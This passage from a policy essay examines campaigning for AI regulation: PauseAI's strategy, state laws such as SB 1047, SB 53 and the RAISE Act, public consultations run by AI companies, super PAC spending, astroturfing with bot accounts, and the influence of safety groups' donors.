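Thirteen people could still be enough to get noticed. In Australia, a politician's aide told a PauseAI volunteer that no constituent had ever raised AI with the office, and one volunteer's letter to a Tasmanian MP brought the offer of a meeting. The first few letters on a subject probably count for more than the next hundred. But 13 people cannot threaten an MP's majority, and an MP who knew that the other 991,600 members lived abroad might wonder whether it was a foreign campaign.

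Members abroad cannot make up for this with money either, since American law bars foreigners without permanent residence from giving to candidates. The restrictions on foreign groups that affected Amnesty are another obstacle. These members are more useful persuading their own governments. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* points out that a treaty often begins with a few countries, and that AI chips depend on a handful of companies, including the Dutch maker of the machines that print them. Thirty organised voters in the right Dutch town may have more influence on that company than thousands in Kansas.

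A reader of PauseAI's post nevertheless guessed that a treaty was three times more likely to succeed if American politicians started it than if Australian ones did. He admitted he had no evidence for the number. If it is about right, a campaign should work in Australia only if it can win over politicians there for less than a third of what it costs in America. It may be able to, since few people lobby Australian MPs on AI. China is a harder case because nobody can run this kind of campaign there.

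### Why popularity is not enough

The American polls that Hendrix compared show broad support for slowing AI. In another, conducted for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025, 64 per cent did not want superhuman AI developed until it was proved safe, or ever. But the issue's salience, which is how much it matters to people when they vote or act, appeared low in 2025. Hardly anyone named AI that year in response to Gallup's regular question about the country's most important problem. The number may have grown since the break-in at Hugging Face and the resignations this autumn.

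A legislator has to consider both. Suppose that out of 1,000 voters 700 support an AI bill and 150 oppose it. If one supporter in 100 would change their vote over it, and one opponent in ten, a legislator who votes for the bill gains

700 × 0.01 = 7

votes and loses 15. The popular choice costs her eight votes. If salience among supporters rises to one in 20, she gains 35 votes and loses 15, although nobody has changed sides. A campaign that already has the support of 70 per cent of the public would therefore gain little from raising that to 75, and a lot from getting more of its supporters to care.

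Data centres show how an AI issue can come to matter to voters. They use a lot of electricity and water, and people who live nearby can see the buildings and their own power bills. In November 2025 two Democrats beat sitting members of Georgia's utility commission, with more than 60 per cent of the vote, after a campaign about electricity prices that featured data centres prominently. In Virginia, John McAuliff won a Republican seat in the state legislature after campaigning against the spread of data centres. These results are only suggestive, because Democrats did well generally that day, and they are evidence about electricity bills more than about runaway AI.

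PauseAI tries to build on this kind of concern. Its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" starts with employment and moves on to catastrophe. The French chapter used it to collect more than 70 personal accounts and prompt an estimated 1,000 emails to politicians. It's unclear whether people who write about their jobs will later write about extinction, and the group doesn't seem to have tested this.

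Governments sometimes act without public pressure. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. A reader raised this as an objection to PauseAI, which conceded that politicians do not always need a constituency. Fournes answered that another official can undo such a decision as quickly as the first made it, and the department did let the models return within three weeks, on 1 July. A movement would be most useful in defending a restriction that companies were trying to remove.

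### California's vetoed bill and the laws that followed

SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, was popular, but its supporters could not make the governor suffer politically for rejecting it. Scott Wiener, a state senator, wrote it to cover models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to prepare a way to shut their models down, hire outside auditors every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of damage worth at least $500 million, and it would have let the state sue violators.

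The bill passed the lower house by about three to one in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. His first objection is partly right, because a small model in a hospital can also do harm, but the bill was meant to address catastrophes that only the most powerful models seemed able to cause. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress had also opposed the bill. Legislators could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds majority, but California's legislature had not overridden a veto in more than 40 years.

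Polls disagreed about how popular SB 1047 was. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found support rising from 59 to 70 per cent over the summer. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found only 28 per cent in favour after describing it in unflattering terms. That the wording made such a difference suggests many respondents had not thought hard about the bill. Newsom could discount even the higher figure, because he could not run for governor again and few Californians were likely to base their vote for president on an AI bill.

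He appointed experts to suggest an alternative, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it bars them from punishing employees who warn of dangers. It leaves out the earlier bill's outside audits and its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Companies can be fined for not following their own frameworks, but they mostly choose the limits themselves, which is the weakness the UN panel complained about.

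In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in less than a day, so the publicity will probably deter it more than the fine.

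Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Audits had been one of the main provisions of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed less than two years earlier. The sponsors in all three states had to accept weaker rules than SB 1047's on what companies may release, but each law gave the next legislature something to copy and strengthen. Campaigners who gave up after the veto would have missed the chance to help write these laws.

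## Public consultations run by AI companies, and industry money

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all run or paid for public consultations on AI, and people connected with the industry have spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections. Both activities carry a risk of capture, because those who pay to find out or influence what the public wants usually have a stake in the answer.

### How public input entered a trained model

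In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked ordinary Americans to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic already trained its models on a "constitution", a list of written principles. In part of that training, a model compares two possible answers, picks the one that better fits a principle, and learns from its own choices, so a different list produces a somewhat different model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they made the public's list:

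1. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, though not in race, which it did not track. The organisers screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it.
2. The organisers wrote 21 example statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Participants voted on these and on each other's statements, and could add their own after casting 30 votes.
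3. Moderators cut 1,127 statements to 275. They removed duplicates, abuse and anything that a constitution could not achieve, such as a demand that the AI report crimes.
4. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. It then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it.
5. The organisers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's constitution contained, and reworded them as instructions to the model.

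Multiplying the shares stops the larger group from simply outvoting the smaller one. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 40 per cent of the smaller one like a statement, about three-quarters of all participants agree with it, but its score is

0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38,

well below the cut-off of 0.723. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless calls the process a kind of majority rule. That is true for minorities too small to form a group of their own. If 50 members of a religious minority belonged to the larger group, which had 708 people, and all of them rejected a statement, they would lower its agreement there by only seven percentage points.

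The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on being accessible to disabled people. The models did equally well in mathematics and general knowledge. On a test for social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories. Human raters slightly preferred Anthropic's version for harmlessness, equivalent to it winning 53 comparisons out of 100. Nobody directly measured how well either model followed its principles, and the organisers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. The experiment is therefore good evidence that public input need not make a model worse, but weaker evidence that the model did what the public asked.

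Outsiders can check much of this, because the organisers published the anonymised votes and the code. The exercise changed Anthropic's products very little. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, about accessibility for disabled people, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. Landemore points out in Noema that a small internal team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from outside experts and from the model itself.

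### Interviews, grants and forums

Anthropic's next consultation was much larger. In December 2025 the company invited everyone with an account on its Claude chatbot to be interviewed by it, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week, according to *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The company wrote the questions, which covered people's hopes first and then their worries. It used Claude to sort the answers, and a small team of its researchers analysed them. Outsiders can read selected quotations. The company says that such interviews "help shape how we build Claude", but the most specific consequence it reports is another study, on users' wellbeing.

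In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to design public consultations. It gave each team $100,000 and required them to publish their findings and code. The teams had more freedom than Anthropic's participants, but OpenAI did not have to use anything they built. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that it fell far short of what the company's reach would allow. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people on its rules for how its models should behave, and changed some passages where respondents disagreed.

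Meta's consultations came closest to a citizens' assembly. In 2022 nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met online in small groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with Meta on this event and two later forums about AI chatbots. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, the lab's associate director, Siu (2025), counts 1,500 people from six countries in the two AI forums, while Landemore puts each above 1,000. Participants received briefing papers and questioned experts. Meta chose the subjects, Stanford helped to analyse and publish the results, and Siu names no decision that Meta changed because of them. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passage only after Reuters asked about it. People who had spent a weekend discussing chatbots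 for Meta would probably have objected to that rule if they had seen it.

### What a company's users can and cannot tell it

Landemore would start her three-tier plan on company platforms because of their reach and speed. In one week, Anthropic interviewed about 800 times as many people as the 2021 Global Assembly brought together over 11 weeks, and did so in 70 languages without hiring interpreters. A company can also change its own product without waiting for a legislature.

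But a company's users are not a representative sample of the public. About 29 per cent of Anthropic's interviews came from North America, which has under 5 per cent of the world's people, and about 2.5 per cent came from sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 15 per cent. Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China.

Anthropic (2026) also commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans, weighted to match the population. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54 per cent worried about job losses, compared with 70 per cent of people who did not use AI. The heaviest users were also much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped, though they wanted government involvement about as often as everyone else (74 per cent against 71). A consultation of users would therefore estimate public support for regulation roughly correctly but underestimate support for a slowdown. Interviewing more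 users would not correct this error. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million replies to a presidential poll, largely from people with telephones or cars, and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose an election in which he won 46 of the 48 states.

In the same survey, only 15 per cent of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing that. But a company that runs a consultation chooses the questions. Participants in 2023 could tell Anthropic how a chatbot should behave, but not whether to build a more powerful one.

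Using AI to summarise the answers adds another source of error. Landemore cites a comparison by *The Economist* of 25 leading models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries. The models often gave more extreme answers than the average person, some were more secular or individualist than any country in the survey, and as a group their answers varied less than people's do. The comparison measured the values that models express, not how faithfully they summarise other people's, so it is a reason to check the summaries but doesn't prove them wrong.

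An error of this kind does not shrink as the number of interviews grows. If 5 per cent of people want the companies to stop, and the software files a quarter of them under "wants more safety", the report will show 3.75 per cent, whether 80,000 or 800,000 people were interviewed. The best remedy is for outsiders to read a few hundred randomly chosen transcripts and compare their own sorting with the software's. Participants would have to agree to this in advance, since people tell a chatbot about their illnesses and their employers. Landemore suggests having several models debate the summary and keeping a record of their disagreements, but admits that a few companies would control all the models.

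### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies or their executives have financed both sides of the dispute over AI regulation in American elections. American election law lets a "super PAC", a type of political committee, raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The largest in AI, Leading the Future, opposes candidates who want stricter AI regulation or a halt to new data centres. Its early backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who promised $50 million together with his wife, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. The rival network, Public First, supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

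The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to an analysis by *The Intercept* cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Of this, $21.3 million, or 42 per cent, went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher. It is hard to know whether the money decided the race, because Bores also had millions spent on his side, and Lasher had local support unrelated to AI. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". But legislators elsewhere may conclude that sponsoring an AI bill brings a well-funded opponent, which would help the industry more than the outcome of one race.

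Only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending went to contested general election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million in cash. Spending little on contested races makes sense for an industry that wants allies in both parties. In a safe district, the primary decides who will hold the seat, fewer people vote in it, and spending on it does not antagonise the other party.

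Voters often could not tell what the money was for. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah one ad praised a Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", while in Texas another praised a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Because such ads were not about AI regulation, a win for a candidate they supported does not show that the public opposes it.

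The Brockmans had given the super PAC Leading the Future $25 million by June, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI says it neither funds nor directs the super PAC, but Transformer found that one of the PAC's operatives had called the company a "corporate funder" with "a say". *The Intercept* found that Leading the Future had passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks the disclosure rules. OpenAI's employees complained to its policy chief in May, and the company publicly distanced itself from the super PAC on 1 June. By the end of September, Brockman had reportedly decided not to pay the rest of his pledge. Criticism can therefore reduce this kind of spending, at least when the donor is well known and has colleagues who disapprove.

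### Invented reporters and fake accounts

Astroturfing, paid or automated activity made to look like spontaneous public opinion, is harder to trace than an election ad. Most of the evidence of astroturfing about AI comes from Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, which is a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety and so takes a side in the dispute.

In April 2026 a lawyer at Encode, a group that lobbies for AI laws, received an email from a "Michael Chen" asking for written answers for an article about a Tennessee bill. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* reported that Chen was a bot and that his publication, *The Wire by Acutus*, attacked critics of the AI industry. According to Tom's Hardware, the site had published 94 articles since late December, and a detection tool rated 69 per cent of them as entirely machine-written. Such tools make mistakes,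 but nobody could find a real Michael Chen. Model Republic linked the site to Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for the super PAC Leading the Future. The super PAC is therefore a plausible funder of the site, though there is no published record of a payment.

A larger operation took Nvidia's side in the argument over selling advanced chips to China. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* identified more than 400 apparently false accounts that had posted thousands of times since November 2025. They insulted members of Congress, attacked Anthropic and dismissed calls to slow AI down. The accounts also promoted one side in Sudan's civil war, so they probably belong to a firm with several clients. Nvidia said it had tried and failed to find out who was behind them. In a separate case, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers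 to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to share pro-industry articles. One post stated that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. The other payers are not known for certain.

Some of the people who attack AI safety campaigns are real and unpaid. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts, mainly from the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Many came from people tied to the industry or the White House, but some prominent critics had no known link to either. Most of these people were arguing under their own names, which is a normal part of politics.

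Fake accounts have also posted against the industry. In June OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* reported a group of banned ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, that had written comments blaming data centres for high electricity bills. In August X announced that it had found 200 such accounts within a Chinese bot farm. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Clemson University researcher then traced 59 of them and found that none had received any likes or replies. X's announcement had 3.2 million views. Both companies belong to groups that build data centres, so both benefit if the public thinks opposition to data centres comes from Beijing. A citizens' movement should expect the same accusation and will need a membership list that can withstand checking.

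Nobody has measured whether the pro-industry accounts persuade anyone. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, a post for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, guesses that they work because journalists and officials spend so much time on X. He concedes that nobody knows for sure who runs them. He also asks worried readers to post their own opinions repeatedly. Such posting is honest, since the people and opinions are real, but a few enthusiasts who post every day also make a view look more common than it is.

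### The cost of fake members and of keeping them out

This kind of fraud predates chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A group financed by broadband companies had paid for about 8.5 million of them, mostly submitted under real people's names without their consent, and one student had used software to submit another 7.7 million. The investigation needed the power to demand documents and took four years, ending long after the commission had made its decision.

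Those comments were easy to spot because so many were identical. AI can make each one different, at little extra cost. If a model writes a million words for $15, then 100,000 comments of 200 words each cost

100,000 × 200 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $300.

Paying people $15 an hour to write 100,000 comments, at twelve an hour, would cost $125,000. AI models can also write biographies for a movement's invented members and answer its emails for years. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), by David Altman, a political scientist in Chile, warns that AI could draft a ballot measure, organise the collection of signatures and fill online forums with invented supporters. Altman's remedies include hidden markers in AI-generated content and independent audits of algorithms. Markers help only against people who use a model that adds them, and anyone can run an open model that does not.

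A citizens' body could ask for identity documents instead, but that would exclude the roughly 800 million people who have no official proof of identity. Others would rather not give a political campaign a copy of their passport, with good reason in countries such as Russia that prosecute members of banned groups. Even a mild check reduces membership, as ICANN's posted codes did. Iris scans can establish that each account belongs to a different person without recording a name. But the best-known system, World, was co-founded by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, so a movement to restrain OpenAI could hardly ask its members to register with it. Authorities in Spain and Kenya have also ordered World to stop collecting scans.

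Random checks are cheaper and more private. If 5 per cent of a membership list is fake, the chance that 100 randomly chosen members all turn out to be real is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6 per cent.

An outside auditor could meet 100 members in person to check that they are real, then publish the result and destroy the names. Phone calls would not be enough because AI can now imitate a voice, and meeting in person is easier for a federation with local groups. Audits would reveal widespread fraud but not which other members were fake, so the body would still need identity checks for anything decided by a close vote.

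### The campaigners' own donors

Groups that warn about AI also depend on rich donors, several of whom made their money in technology. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has been one of the largest funders of AI safety work, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds many safety groups, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Critics therefore accuse these groups of promoting rules that would protect Anthropic from smaller rivals. Other critics, including researchers who want more attention paid to fraud, surveillance and working conditions, object that these donors have made extinction the main subject of debate.

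Johnston agrees that the safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism, but replies that the accusation applies equally to their accusers. This is true, but it does not answer the criticism. A better reply is that many donors gave because they were already worried, and that some of the best-known warnings cost the people who gave them money. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

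Donors can still shape a debate without changing anyone's mind, because their funding helps decide which groups survive. If a foundation funded five new groups worried about extinction and none of five worried about jobs, then after three years the first five could have staff, reports and contacts in the legislature, while most of the others had closed. The same selection works in the industry's favour when a company decides which economists or think tanks to support. It affects how often legislators hear about each danger, but not whether that danger is real.

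A single large gift affects an organisation differently from regular grants. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars, without conditions. He cannot threaten to withdraw it, so the institute is freer than PauseAI, which has come close to running out of money. But an organisation with such a fund also does not need its supporters' approval.

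### What is known about safeguards

A limit on what any one donor may give is the most direct protection. American tax law has a weak version. To count as a public charity, an organisation normally has to get at least a third of its support from the public, and it may count each private donor's gifts only up to 2 per cent of its total. But gifts from other public charities usually count in full, so a billionaire's money can qualify after passing through an intermediary. A voluntary cap could be stricter. With a budget of $1 million and a cap of 5 per cent, a group needs at least 20 donors, and losing any one of them would be survivable. Raising the whole sum from people who give $10 a month would take

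$1,000,000 / $120 ≈ 8,300 people.

Amnesty raises most of its money this way, but its secret funding crisis showed that rules about donations do not stop leaders from doing private favours.

Published accounts help outsiders notice conflicts of interest, as the criticism of Brockman's gifts shows. They are much less useful when the money passes through a company with an unfamiliar name. Medicine has the longest experience of disclosure, and disclosure has not been enough there. A 2017 Cochrane review combined studies of drug and device trials and found that industry-sponsored trials reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than the rest, although medical journals had required authors to declare their funding for years. Some of the difference may arise because companies choose to test promising products. Readers who know who paid for a study still cannot easily work out how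 far to discount it.

A funder has less control over a consultation when outsiders choose the experts and write the briefing papers. Meta's partnership with Stanford made its forums more independent than Anthropic's interviews, but Meta still chose the subject, which no company has left to outsiders.

Publishing the raw data takes little effort and seems to work better. Anyone who doubts how Anthropic and its partner selected the public's principles in 2023 can apply another scoring rule to the same votes and see which statements are still selected. But they can't use the data to find out how people would have answered questions that nobody asked. An assembly that took company money could address this by letting its members add a question of their own, and by getting the company to agree beforehand to publish a reply to each recommendation, with reasons for any it rejects.
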